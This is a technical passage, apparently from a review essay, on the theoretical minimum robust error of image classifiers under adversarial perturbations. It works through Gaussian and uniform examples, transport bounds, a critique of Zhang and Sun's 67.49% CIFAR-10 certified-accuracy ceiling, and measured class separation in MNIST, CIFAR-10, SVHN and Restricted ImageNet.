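|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.28% | 2.28% |
| 0.1 | 2.29% | 2.87% |
| 0.5 | 2.73% | 6.68% |
| 1 | 4.15% | 15.87% |
| 2 | 9.97% | 50% |

At ε = 0.1, an attacker adds about 0.6 percentage points to the error, while random noise adds about 0.018 points, roughly 33 times less. Noise pushes an example away from the boundary as often as towards it. For small ε these effects nearly cancel, so the error added by noise is proportional to ε², while the error added by an attacker is proportional to ε. This cancellation depends on the posterior changing gradually. In the uniform example the label switches abruptly at 0, so both errors grow linearly, as ε/4 for noise and ε for an attacker.

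### Many small changes at once

The difference is much larger in many dimensions. Suppose the data have 3,072 coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has colour values, and each coordinate has mean 0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, with independent normal noise of variance 1. A single coordinate barely separates the classes, but all of them together separate the classes well. The Euclidean distance from each class mean to the midpoint between them is 0.05 × √3072 ≈ 2.77, so β = Q(2.77), or about 0.28%.

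An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move every coordinate by about 0.031 towards the other class. This shrinks the means to ±0.0186 and the distance to about 1.03, so R* = Q(1.03), or about 15%. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that no attack within the budget does better. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would raise R* only to Q(2.27), or about 1.2%.

Random noise from the same ℓ∞ neighbourhood has almost no effect on the error. The best ordinary classifier sums the coordinates and outputs the sign of the total, which has a mean of about ±154 and a standard deviation of 55. The attacker's small changes all point the same way and shift the total by 96, whereas random changes of the same maximum size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 1. Random noise raises this classifier's error by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, so β_ε is still about 0.28%, while R* is more than fifty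 times larger.

This model does not accurately describe images. Pixel values between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation of 1, neighbouring pixels are far from independent, and no one has shown that cats and dogs differ by a small constant shift in every pixel. But the example does show that a problem can have almost no ambiguity and be insensitive to noise while still having a high R*.

The coordinates need not be equally informative. Bhagoji and colleagues show that an ℓ∞ attacker's best move is to shrink each coordinate's mean by the budget, or to zero if the mean is smaller than the budget. Features weaker than ε then carry no information at all. Suppose one coordinate has means ±1.5 and the other 3,071 have means ±0.03, which is just under 8/255:

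| Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary classifier (uses all coordinates) | 1.3% | 17.7% |
| Best robust classifier (uses only the strong coordinate) | 6.7% | 7.1% |

Robustness lowers ordinary accuracy here, but not in the example with equal means, where the sum of the coordinates is the best basis for a decision with or without an attacker.

The best classifier can also change under ℓ2 attacks if some coordinates are noisier than others. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the optimal weights as (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, I is the identity matrix, and τ is zero without an attacker and increases with the attacker's budget. The best robust classifier thus weights the coordinates as if each had additional noise of variance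 τ. It relies less on coordinates that are useful only because they contain little noise, since a small deliberate change can make them misleading.

### The attacker as a mover of distributions

The lower bound for the Gaussian classes came from moving each class as a whole. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that one can describe every attack in this way. They use the ∞-Wasserstein distance W∞ between two distributions, which is the smallest δ such that one can turn the first into the second without moving any probability mass farther than δ. For any classifier, the robust error equals the largest ordinary error that results when an adversary replaces the class distributions p₀ and p₁ by some p₀′ and p₁′ with

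W∞(p₀, p₀′) ≤ ε and W∞(p₁, p₁′) ≤ ε

The limit on distance has to apply to all of the mass. Suppose one class always sits at 0, the other is uniform between 0 and 1, and ε = 1/4. Only the half of the second class below 1/2 conflicts with the first, so R* = 25%. If the limit applied to the average distance instead, the adversary could spread both classes uniformly between 0 and 1/2, which would move each by 1/4 on average and raise the lowest possible error to 50%.

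R* is the result when the classifier comes first and the adversary chooses the moves in response. If the adversary has to commit to the moves first, the best reply is the Bayes classifier for the moved distributions, so the adversary can guarantee an error equal to the largest Bayes error that any permitted moves create. This second value cannot exceed the first, because going second is never a disadvantage. Pydi and Jog prove that for two classes the values are equal in ordinary d-dimensional space with any norm, whatever the proportions of the classes. (Their abstract calls R* the "minimum Bayes error" between such distributions, but the theorems take the maximum.)

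They extend the result to other spaces in which any two inputs have a midpoint, so the adversary can move two conflicting examples to the same point. In the uniform example, the adversary moves the positive examples between 0 and 0.2 left by 0.1, and the negative examples between −0.2 and 0 right by 0.1. Both groups now cover the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 evenly. Together they make up 20% of the data, and any classifier is wrong on half of them, which gives the 10% error found earlier by pairing.

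The equality means that the adversary has a best attack that requires no knowledge of the classifier, so Frank interprets the worst-case distributions as optimal adversarial attacks. A classifier that is optimal against this one attack may still be a poor defence. In the uniform example, both labels are equally likely between −0.1 and 0.1 after the adversary's moves, so every output there gives the same error against this attack. A classifier that alternates rapidly between the labels in that interval has 10% error against this attack but 20% robust error, because every example within 0.2 of the boundary can be moved to a point that the classifier labels wrongly.

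With three or more classes, R* can exceed the largest Bayes error an adversary can create. In the earlier triangle with sides of 1.9, R* is 2/3, but an adversary who moves each example to either of its two overlaps with equal probability creates a Bayes error of 1/2. No adversary can create a larger one, because the randomised classifier described earlier is right half the time however the examples are moved.

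### Fitting the convolved distribution

Zhang and Sun also claim that optimising for certified robustness amounts to fitting a classifier to the convolved distribution. If that were true, the Bayes classifier of the convolved distribution would always have the highest possible robust accuracy. It does not in the earlier three-point example, where label A is at 0 (probability 0.4), label B is at −1.5 and 1.5 (0.3 each), and ε = 1.

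After convolution, A has density 0.2 between −1 and 1, and B has density 0.15 from 0.5 to 2.5 and from −2.5 to −0.5. Where they overlap, A is more likely, so the Bayes classifier outputs A everywhere between −1 and 1. It is then wrong somewhere in the neighbourhood of each B example:

| Classifier | Accuracy on the convolved distribution | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs A between −1 and 1, B elsewhere | 85% | 40% |
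| Outputs A strictly between −0.5 and 0.5, B elsewhere | 80% | 60% |
| Outputs B everywhere | 60% | 60% |

The best classifier for random perturbation has the lowest robust accuracy of the three. It is correct on three quarters of the neighbourhood of each B example, and accuracy on the convolved distribution counts that fraction. Robust accuracy counts an example only if the classifier is correct on its entire neighbourhood. Zhang and Sun's derivation begins with an objective that rounds any fraction below 100% down to zero, but its conclusion would follow only without this rounding.

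The inequality β_ε ≤ R* still holds, with β_ε at 15% and R* at 40%. The convolved distribution therefore gives a correct lower bound, but it does not give the value of R* and is an unreliable guide to which classifier is most robust.

### What sets the growth of R*

In the examples with a single boundary, R* rises with ε because more examples come within reach of that boundary. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, make this precise for any distribution with two classes. For a given classifier, let E be the amount by which its ordinary error exceeds β. Let B be the probability that an input has both outputs somewhere in its neighbourhood. Then

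½ (E + B) ≤ robust error − β ≤ E + B

The proof considers each input separately. If the classifier's output is constant throughout the neighbourhood, an attack doesn't change the input's excess error. If both outputs occur, the attacker can always cause an error, so the error at that input is 1. The Bayes classifier's error there is between 0 and ½, so the excess is between ½ and 1.

The Bayes classifier has E = 0, so R* − β is at most the probability mass within ε of its boundary. For the Gaussian classes with ε = 1, this mass is 15.7%, and R* exceeds β by 13.6 percentage points. For small ε, the excess is about half of the mass, because labels near the Gaussian boundary are almost evenly split between the classes and the Bayes classifier already misclassifies many of those examples. In the uniform example, the labels are certain up to the boundary, so the excess equals the whole mass.

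A more complicated boundary can make R* grow faster than in proportion to ε. Suppose the Bayes classifier has many small islands of one label within the other. Keeping an island adds robust error along its edges, roughly in proportion to ε. Relabelling it to match its surroundings adds ordinary error, which is small if the island is narrow and its label is only slightly more likely than the alternative. The best robust classifier relabels the islands where doing so adds less error than keeping them, but with many islands the total added error can still be large.

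Zhang and colleagues calculate this cost for the worst distribution in a broad family. Two numbers describe the family:

- The smoothness s limits how fast the posterior can change. For s ≤ 1, it changes by at most a constant times t^s over a distance t. For larger s, similar limits apply to its derivatives. If the smoothness differs between directions, s is that of the least smooth one.
- The margin exponent a limits how many inputs are ambiguous. The share of inputs whose posterior is within t of 50% is at most a constant times t^a.

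For ℓ2 perturbations, the largest possible R* − β grows as follows:

| Condition | Growth with ε |
|---|---|
| a·s < 1 | ε^(s(1+a)/(1+s)) |
| a·s = 1 and s > 1 | ε·log(e/ε) |
| a·s > 1, or a·s = 1 and s ≤ 1 | ε |

With s = 1 and a = ½, the exponent is ¾, so dividing ε by 16 divides the worst-case excess by only 8. A classifier trained on n examples has a further error that shrinks as n grows, but the excess due to ε remains even if the distribution is known exactly.

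The same paper finds a conflict between learning robust classification and learning ordinary classification. In one dimension, with s = 1, a = ½ and ε = n^(−1/2), the robust excess can shrink as fast as n^(−3/8), but only as n^(−1/3) if the classifier must also learn ordinary classification at the best possible rate. Ignoring constants, this makes the robust excess larger by a factor of n^(1/24), which is below 2 even for a million examples. All these results assume that the inputs fill a cube with a density that is nowhere close to zero. Photographs do not satisfy this assumption, since most combinations of pixel values look like static, so the exponents do not carry over directly to CIFAR-10.

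Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove that the distance between the best robust boundary and the Bayes boundary is at most of order ε where the Bayes boundary is smooth and of order √ε where it may have corners. They assume that one class becomes clearly more likely than the other with distance from the Bayes boundary.

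A balance of gains and losses determines where the robust boundary lies. Pushing it outward from the region labelled 1 makes some class 1 examples robustly correct, namely those at a depth of ε inside the region. It also turns the class 0 examples at a distance of ε outside into errors. At a flat optimal boundary the two densities must be equal:

f₁(ε inside) = f₀(ε outside)

For two Gaussian classes with equal variances, the optimal boundary stays at the midpoint for every ε. It moves for two Gaussian classes centred at 0 with standard deviations 2 and 1, a case that Pydi and Jog solved in 2019. The Bayes classifier predicts the wider class beyond ±1.36, while the best robust classifier at ε = 0.5 predicts it only beyond ±2.35.

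The layer outside a bulge in the boundary has a larger area than the layer inside, so if the densities are equal, pushing the boundary outward loses more robust accuracy than it gains. For a disc of radius 10ε, the gain and loss balance when the density of class 1 inside is 22% higher than the density of class 0 outside. Robust classifiers therefore tend to trim bulges and fill in dents.

Near a smooth boundary the two classes are almost equally likely, so shifting the boundary by a distance of order ε lowers ordinary accuracy by only order ε². This suggests that for small ε most of the rise in R* comes from examples that would be vulnerable to perturbation with any boundary in that area, and little comes from moving the boundary. But the constants matter in high dimensions. Morris and colleagues note that the constant in their bound for smooth boundaries typically grows in proportion to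 the number of dimensions. In the example with 3,071 weak coordinates, the boundary was flat and the perturbation budget was only 8/255, yet the best robust classifier had five times the ordinary error of the Bayes classifier.

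## The Bayes-error ceiling calculated for CIFAR-10 and other datasets

Zhang and Sun report that the best certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. To investigate whether the slow progress was due to training methods or to a limit imposed by the data, they calculated such a limit and got 67.49% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Since the Bayes error β is only a few percent, nearly all of the gap between this limit and 100% would come from perturbation rather than from images that are already ambiguous.

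The calculation does not establish this ceiling. Its formula can give a far higher error than R*, even when the data distribution is known exactly. The distribution of images is unknown, so the result also depends on how one estimates it.

### The method

The method needs the density of each class, meaning how much probability the class has near each possible input. A dataset supplies only separate examples. Kernel density estimation turns them into a density by placing a small mound of probability, called a kernel, on each example and adding up the mounds:

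f̂_k(x) = (π_k / n_k) Σ_i K_w(x − x_i)

Here x_i are the n_k examples of class k, π_k is the share of the data in that class, and K_w is a bump-shaped function of width w, often a Gaussian with standard deviation w. A very small w produces a separate spike at each example, while a very large w smooths the estimate into one broad hump that hides all detail.

The remaining steps use these densities:

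1. Convolve each class density with the uniform density on the perturbation neighbourhood. This gives the convolved distribution, with density q(x) and posteriors q(k|x).
2. Assign each point its likeliest label under the convolved distribution, and discard the other labels.
3. Convolve the result a second time. Some points now have more than one label, because they lie within ε of a boundary between the labels from step 2. Call the set of these points K.
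4. Count all the probability in K as error. Outside K, count only the probability of the less likely labels.

Step 4 is Equation 27 of the paper:

ζ = ∫_K q(x) dx + ∫_{outside K} (1 − max_k q(k|x)) q(x) dx

Zhang and Sun treat ζ as the irreducible robust error and 1 − ζ as the ceiling on certified robust accuracy. The formula's result, ζ, can differ from the true minimum, R*, so the two symbols need to stay separate.

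The formula works for the earlier example on a line, with 5% of the labels flipped and ε = 0.1. The most likely label after convolution is still the sign of x, so K runs from −0.1 to 0.1, and the formula reduces to the same sum that gave R* = 14.5%.

### The results

Zhang and Sun applied the method to Moons, Chan, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Moons consists of two interlocking half-circles of points with added Gaussian noise, and its densities have an exact formula. Chan is also two-dimensional with two classes, but its densities are irregular and have to be estimated. FashionMNIST contains 28×28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Zhang and Sun also trained a network on each dataset with a leading certified training method and measured its certified robust accuracy.

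| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | β | β after convolution | ζ | Certified accuracy achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.15 | 8.54% | 9.24% | 14.28% | 84.24% |
| Chan | 0.15 | 5.39% | 9.66% | – | 32.35% (as printed) |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | 3.1% | – | 25.0% | 73.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.2% | – | 32.5% or 32.7% | 60.12% |

The paper reports β for the two image sets only as a range, 3.1% to 5.2%. It also states that ζ is at least six times β for both sets, which is true only if FashionMNIST has the lower β.

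Convolution raises β by 8% of its value on Moons and by nearly 80% on Chan. Zhang and Sun attribute the difference to the shape of the densities. The Moons densities are already smooth, but the Chan densities change sharply near the centre, where convolution even reverses which class is more likely.

The paper's CIFAR-10 figures are slightly inconsistent. A ceiling of 67.49% implies an error of 32.51%, but the text reports an error of 32.7%. The paper also reports that the largest gap between a ceiling and the accuracy achieved is 7.1 points, which fits 32.7% better (67.3 − 60.12 = 7.18). It does not explain the mismatch, which is too small to affect the argument.

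The figure for Chan is a bigger problem because it implies an impossible ceiling. Chan's two classes are equally likely, so a classifier that always outputs the same label has a robust accuracy of 50%. An achieved accuracy of 32.35% and a gap of at most 7.1 points would put the ceiling below 40%. The most likely explanation is a misprint, perhaps an error rate printed as an accuracy. A follow-up paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024), reports networks that reach about 70% on Chan under a looser definition of robustness, and it describes the ceilings for the two definitions as close.

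Zhang and Sun infer from the large difference between β and ζ on images that something other than the data's inherent uncertainty limits robustness. They think it is probably the new uncertainty created when labels spread from examples to their neighbourhoods.

No trained network's certified accuracy exceeded its calculated ceiling, and the ceilings fell as ε grew, as they should. These checks are weak, though. Certified accuracy can be low simply because a network is poor or hard to verify, so a ceiling of 90% on CIFAR-10 would also have passed the first check.

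### What the formula measures

The three-point example in the previous section refutes the paper's Theorem 1, which equates training for certified robustness with fitting the convolved distribution. The proof omits the step that rounds partly correct neighbourhoods down to zero, on the grounds that rounding down is monotone. Monotone rounding preserves the order of single numbers but can change the order of averages. For example, a classifier that is right on 75% of each of two neighbourhoods averages 75%, and one that is right on all of the first neighbourhood and none of the second averages 50%. After rounding, the first classifier averages 0% and the second still averages 50%.

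Equation 27 has a different flaw. It requires robustness at points that have already been perturbed. Two examples are enough to show this, one with label A at 0 and one with label B at 2.5ε, each with probability ½.

1. The neighbourhoods run from −ε to ε and from 1.5ε to 3.5ε, so they do not overlap. A threshold at 1.25ε gives the right label throughout both, and therefore R* = 0.
2. Convolution spreads each label evenly over its own neighbourhood. No point has two labels, so step 2 of the method changes nothing.
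3. The second convolution spreads A from −2ε to 2ε and B from 0.5ε to 4.5ε. The set K, where both labels occur, runs from 0.5ε to 2ε.
4. K contains the last quarter of A's neighbourhood, from 0.5ε to ε, and the first quarter of B's, from 1.5ε to 2ε. Each quarter holds 12.5% of the total probability, so ζ = 25%.

The formula therefore gives a ceiling of 75% for a problem that a single threshold solves with 100% robust accuracy. The first convolution can move the A example from 0 to 0.9ε. The formula then requires every point within ε of 0.9ε to be labelled A, including 1.9ε, which is in B's neighbourhood. But an attacker with a budget of ε cannot move the A example that far.

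In this example, the formula gives zero error only when the two points are at least 3ε apart, but R* is zero whenever they are more than 2ε apart. The calculation also leaves the empty interval between ε and 1.5ε unlabelled. Assigning that interval to the nearer class would enlarge K and raise ζ to 37.5%.

The earlier examples show how much the size of the discrepancy varies:

| Example | R* | ζ |
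|---|---|---|
| Uniform on a line, ε = 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| The same with 5% of labels flipped | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Two Gaussian classes, means ±2, ε = 1 | 15.9% | 19.5% |
| Two points 2.5ε apart | 0% | 25% |
| A at 0, B at −1.5 and 1.5, ε = 1 | 40% | 85% |

In the last row the formula's ceiling is 15%, although a robust accuracy of 60% is attainable.

ζ is never below R* in this table, and there is a general reason. Outside regions without data, ζ is the robust error of a particular classifier, the Bayes classifier of the convolved distribution, when one tests it on the convolved distribution instead of the original one. Suppose that every point has a label, as it does when the densities are positive everywhere. Then:

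1. Move all examples by the same amount u. This does not change R*, because one can move any classifier along with the data.
2. The robust error of every classifier on the moved data is therefore at least R*.
3. The convolved distribution is an average of such moved copies, over all u in the neighbourhood of 0. The robust error of every classifier on it is therefore also at least R*.

Hence ζ ≥ R*. If the densities are correct, the best classifier's robust accuracy is at least 1 − ζ, so 1 − ζ is not a ceiling. Zhang and Sun's follow-up nevertheless presents the formula as equal to the minimum robust error.

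For Moons, where the densities are known, R* is at least the Bayes error after convolution, 9.24%, and at most ζ, 14.28%. The best possible robust accuracy is therefore between 85.72% and 90.76%. The network's certified accuracy of 84.24% is between 1.5 and 6.5 points below that optimum. Zhang and Sun instead interpret the 1.5 points as the largest gain still possible.

### Density estimates in 3,072 dimensions

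For images, the density estimates are a second source of error. Neither paper reports the kernel or kernel width used for the image results.

The kernel matters because kernel density estimation is itself a convolution, which moves each example at random before the method adds any perturbation. Uniform noise of up to 2/255 changes each colour value by about 1.2 brightness steps (root mean square), so a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation above about 1.2 steps moves the images farther than the perturbation under study.

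Suppose a dataset consists of two equally likely images with different labels, and the images differ by 0.02, or about five brightness steps, in each of their 3,072 colour values. Neighbourhoods of radius 2/255 overlap only if no value differs by more than four steps, so these two do not overlap, and both β and R* are zero.

Replacing each image with a Gaussian kernel of width w gives an estimated Bayes error of Q(0.554/w), as in the earlier example with many small changes. Each image is 0.01 × √3072 ≈ 0.554 from the midpoint in Euclidean distance, and an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2/255 can cover about 0.435 of that. The formula gives approximately Q(0.120/w), since the uniform noise from the first convolution adds very little.

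| Kernel width w | Estimated β | ζ at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 8% | 38% |

At a width of 0.2, the result resembles the one for CIFAR-10, with a small β and a ζ of around 30%. But a perfectly robust classifier exists for these two images, so the whole 28% comes from the kernel and the formula. This does not prove that the 32.5% for CIFAR-10 has the same origin, but nobody can rule that out without knowing the kernel width.

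More data normally permits a narrower kernel, but in this many dimensions it makes almost no difference. Scott's rule, a common rule of thumb, sets the kernel width to the standard deviation of the data times n^(−1/(d+4)), where n is the number of examples and d the number of dimensions. This factor is 0.24 for 5,000 examples in two dimensions but 0.997 for the 5,000 training images in each CIFAR-10 class, so each kernel would be almost as wide as the class itself.

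The convolution is also hard to compute. For the two-dimensional sets, Zhang and Sun used a fast Fourier transform, which needs density values on a grid. For images with 3,072 colour values, a grid with only two positions per value would have 2^3072 cells, or about 10^925. The paper does not describe what replaced the grid for images.

Another weakness of comparing β with ζ is that they come from different methods. For images, Zhang and Sun took β from the direct approach of Ishida and colleagues, which uses people's uncertainty about each image and no density estimate. They calculated ζ from kernel density estimates. The difference between β and ζ therefore reflects both the perturbation and the change of method. Isolating the effect of perturbation would require calculating both from the same densities.

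The value of β is also doubtful, since 5.2% is about ten times the upper limit that the best ordinary model's accuracy suggests for CIFAR-10. Zhang and Sun prove in an appendix that β is zero unless the same input occurs with different labels. By that standard, a finite set of distinct images has no Bayes error, and any positive figure depends on assumptions about the wider distribution.

### The objection that image classes are well separated

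Yang and colleagues found that images with different labels are almost always too far apart to conflict, which would make R* on the recorded images close to zero. Zhang and Sun address the objection that Bayes error may then matter less by arguing that some Bayes error is inevitable, because taking and compressing a photograph always loses information. As evidence, they cite the CIFAR-10H votes, in which people disagreed about more than a third of the images (nearly two thirds, by Singh and Pakrashi's count).

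The reply supports the claim that β is above zero, but the objection can hold even if that claim is true. Votes on an image measure doubt about that image's label, not whether an image with another label lies within 2ε of it. Only such conflicts, or doubt about neighbouring inputs, could raise R* far above β. Zhang and Sun themselves attribute only a small part of the 32.5% to inherent ambiguity, and the votes are evidence only for that part.

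A finite dataset can miss conflicts that exist in the full distribution, which is a legitimate reason to estimate densities instead of relying on the sample alone. But the result then depends on how the estimate fills the space between the examples, and in 3,072 dimensions that depends largely on the choice of kernel.

### The bound that remains valid

The approach still gives a valid ceiling on robust accuracy, 1 − β_ε, because β_ε, the Bayes error of the convolved distribution, is a lower bound on R*, as proved in the previous section. This ceiling requires only a correct value of β_ε, not Theorem 1 or Equation 27. For Moons it is 90.76%, and for Chan it is 90.34% if the estimated densities are accurate.

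For CIFAR-10, the valid ceiling must be well above 67.49%, because any classifier's error under random noise is an upper bound on β_ε. In their follow-up, Zhang and Sun trained networks to withstand most random perturbations, then took a majority vote over the outputs for 100 random perturbations of each input. At 2/255, the best of these classifiers correctly labelled 90.77% of the CIFAR-10 test images and gave the same label on at least 90% of each of those images' neighbourhoods. Its accuracy under random noise is therefore at least 0.9077 × 0.9 ≈ 81.7%, and β_ε is at most about 18.3%, allowing for chance in the choice of test images.

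The same calculation for FashionMNIST, with 91.07% at a radius of 0.1, gives a β_ε of at most 18.0%, compared with a ζ of 25.0%. The true β_ε is probably much lower than both limits, because they assume that the classifier is wrong on a tenth of every neighbourhood it handles well and on the whole neighbourhood of every other image. Even if β_ε reached these limits, random perturbation could not justify a ceiling below about 82% on either image set.

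## How far apart the classes are in image datasets

Measuring the distances between images avoids the density estimates that made the 67.49% ceiling uncertain. Two images with different labels conflict at radius ε only if they are at most 2ε apart, so a nearest-neighbour search shows whether a dataset contains any conflicts. The standard image datasets contain almost none. But a dataset is only a sample, and in 3,072 dimensions a sample can look well separated even when the underlying classes touch.

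### The measured distances

Yang and colleagues examined CIFAR-10 and three other datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes). For every training image, they used an exact search to find the closest training image with a different label in the ℓ∞ norm. They then compared every test image with the training images in the same way. The smallest distance in each search is the class separation:

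| Dataset | Usual ε | Conflict threshold 2ε | Separation within the training set | Separation between test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The CIFAR-10 separation of 0.212 equals 54 brightness steps, so any two training images with different labels differ by at least 54 steps in at least one colour value. Two images conflict at radius 8/255 only if no colour value differs by more than 16 steps. On the training images alone, R* is zero at every radius below about 27/255. SVHN has the smallest margin, with a separation 1.5 times the conflict threshold.

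The training-set figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images. One SVHN image appears twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, so no classifier can be right about both copies, even without an attacker. Another SVHN image, labelled 1, is very close to an image labelled 5, and its label is clearly a mistake. Removing these three examples out of 73,257 gives the separation of 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues left out three photographs that each appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy images.

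These exceptions hardly affect R*. A classifier that misclassifies only one copy of each duplicate and all the noisy images makes two errors on SVHN and five on Restricted ImageNet, less than 0.003% of either training set. The duplicates are also ordinary label noise, so they raise the Bayes error as much as they raise R*.

### From separation to a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has a robust accuracy of 100% at radius r. Their classifier gives each class i a score based on the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, and outputs the class with the lowest score:

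f_i(x) = dist(x, class i) / r

The proof has three steps:

1. At an input x from class y, the score of y is 0, because x itself belongs to the class. Every other score is at least 2, because the other classes are at least 2r away.
2. A perturbation of length at most r changes each distance by at most r, by the triangle inequality. Each score therefore changes by at most 1.
3. After the perturbation, the score of y is at most 1 and every other score is at least 1, so y still has the lowest score.

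(Strictly, the classes must be more than 2r apart. At exactly 2r, a perturbed input can be equally close to two classes, and no classifier can be right for both.)

The argument about overlapping neighbourhoods implied that a robust classifier exists when there are no conflicts. The theorem shows that its scores can also change gradually, by at most 1/r per unit of distance.

To test whether practical neural networks can represent a robust classifier, Yang and colleagues trained networks of standard designs with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, the network labelled every test image correctly without an attack and 99.99% correctly under attack. Accuracy under attack was 99.98% on MNIST and 99.90% on SVHN. Standard networks can therefore represent a classifier that is robust on these images, at least against the attack used. This test cannot measure how well the networks would do on new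 images.

### Transport bounds on the same images

The transport theorem uses the distances between images to calculate R* for a set of images. Three groups have applied it or its multi-class extension to image data. Bhagoji and colleagues used 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7, which are cats and horses in CIFAR-10's usual numbering. Pydi and Jog used classes 3 and 5, cats and dogs. Both papers report similar results for other pairs of classes. Dai and colleagues calculated bounds for all ten classes on the full training sets.

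| Calculation | Norm | Budget up to which the bound is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Bhagoji and colleagues, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two classes | ℓ∞ | almost 0.5 |
| Bhagoji and colleagues, CIFAR-10, cats and horses | ℓ∞ | about 0.2 |
| Pydi and Jog, CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | ℓ∞ | at least 40/255 (0.157) |
| Pydi and Jog, CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | ℓ2 | at least 3 |
| Dai and colleagues, MNIST, ten classes | ℓ2 | at least 2 |
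| Dai and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ten classes | ℓ2 | between 2 and 3 |

All these budgets are several times larger than the usual ones. The MNIST budget of 0.5 is the largest possible, because an attacker who can change every pixel by half its range can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

The range in the last row follows from two of the paper's findings. The bound is zero at a budget of 2, and at a budget of 3 the training set contains about three million groups of three mutually conflicting images. These groups don't necessarily force many errors, because they can share images.

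Trained networks make far more errors than these bounds require. Dai and colleagues report that the best certified networks of the time had errors of 60% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 1 and 80% at a budget of 2. Bhagoji and colleagues found that robust training on cats and horses stopped converging beyond a budget of 1.5.

### Why a sample can look separated

The closest pair in a dataset gets closer as the dataset grows, which is why the sample value of R* tends to be too low. For 4,000 images of cats and horses, the first conflict appears at an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.2. For all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, it appears at 0.106, though part of the difference may come from the extra classes.

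A sample can look well separated even when the classes touch, as an artificial example shows. Suppose each input consists of 3,072 independent numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, and the label depends only on whether the first number exceeds ½. The classes touch along the whole boundary, and at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 the argument for the line gives R* = 6.3%. But two random inputs conflict only if every pair of corresponding numbers is within 16/255, and the probability of this is below 10^−2800, so no sample of feasible size would contain a conflict. In a sample of 50,000, even the closest pair with different labels would differ by about 0.9 in some coordinate, so the sample would look far better separated than CIFAR-10.

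Real images are much less random than this, since neighbouring pixels resemble each other. But an experiment by Yang and colleagues points to the same problem in real data. They assigned the labels at random and measured the separation again:

| Dataset | Conflict threshold 2ε | Separation with true labels | Separation with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
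| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

The random-label experiment was meant to show that images of the same class lie closer together than images of different classes, and the smallest distances support that. However, CIFAR-10 with random labels is still separated at twice the conflict threshold, so by the theorem some classifier is robustly correct on all 50,000 randomly labelled training images. On new images with random labels, no classifier could exceed 10% accuracy, with or without an attacker. A separation above 2ε in a dataset of this size is therefore compatible with any value of R*, even 90%.

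The mean distances differ even less. The mean distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest image with a different label is 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones. Most images are far from all other images, whatever their labels.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole classes, while their measurements cover only the available data. They argue that any close images with different labels must be rare, because none appear in the test sets. The CIFAR-10 test set supports a limited version of this claim. None of its 10,000 images conflicts with any of the 50,000 training images, so with 95% confidence fewer than 0.03% of new images would. But the randomly labelled test set passes the same check, with a separation of 0.098 from the training images.

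The measurements show that the recorded images alone give no reason to expect a high R*. Anyone who claims that the data make a large robust error unavoidable has to rely on assumptions about images outside the dataset.

Pydi and Jog show how much such assumptions matter. They replace each image with a Gaussian cloud centred on it, as if the dataset also contained noisy copies of every image. To bound R* for the clouds, they match each image of one class with an image of the other and transport one cloud onto its partner. For two clouds of width σ whose centres are a distance D apart, the earlier Gaussian formula gives a minimum error of

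Q((D/2 − ε)/σ)

For CIFAR-10 cats and dogs at an ℓ2 budget of 3, the bound is zero for the original images and 25% for clouds whose width is half the average distance between the classes. Working backwards from the 25%, that average distance is about 18.4, so the width is about 9.2. The following values are for two clouds at this distance:

| Cloud width σ | No attacker | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ℓ2 budget 3 |
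|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 9.2 | 15.9% | 17.2% | 25% |

At the largest width, most of the 25% is present without any attacker. This width is unrealistic, because it adds noise with a standard deviation of 9.2 to colour values that range from 0 to 1. At a width of 1, which would already make a photograph unrecognisable, the bound is still zero. The same images can therefore give a minimum error of 0% or 25% depending on the assumed density, just as the kernel width could decide the result in Zhang and Sun's calculation.

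### Comparing the 67.49% ceiling with achieved accuracy

The proposed ceiling of 67.49% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 would be disproved by a classifier that exceeds it on test images it has not seen. The training method and the amount of training data would not matter. Neither class separation nor density estimates can establish whether the ceiling is real.

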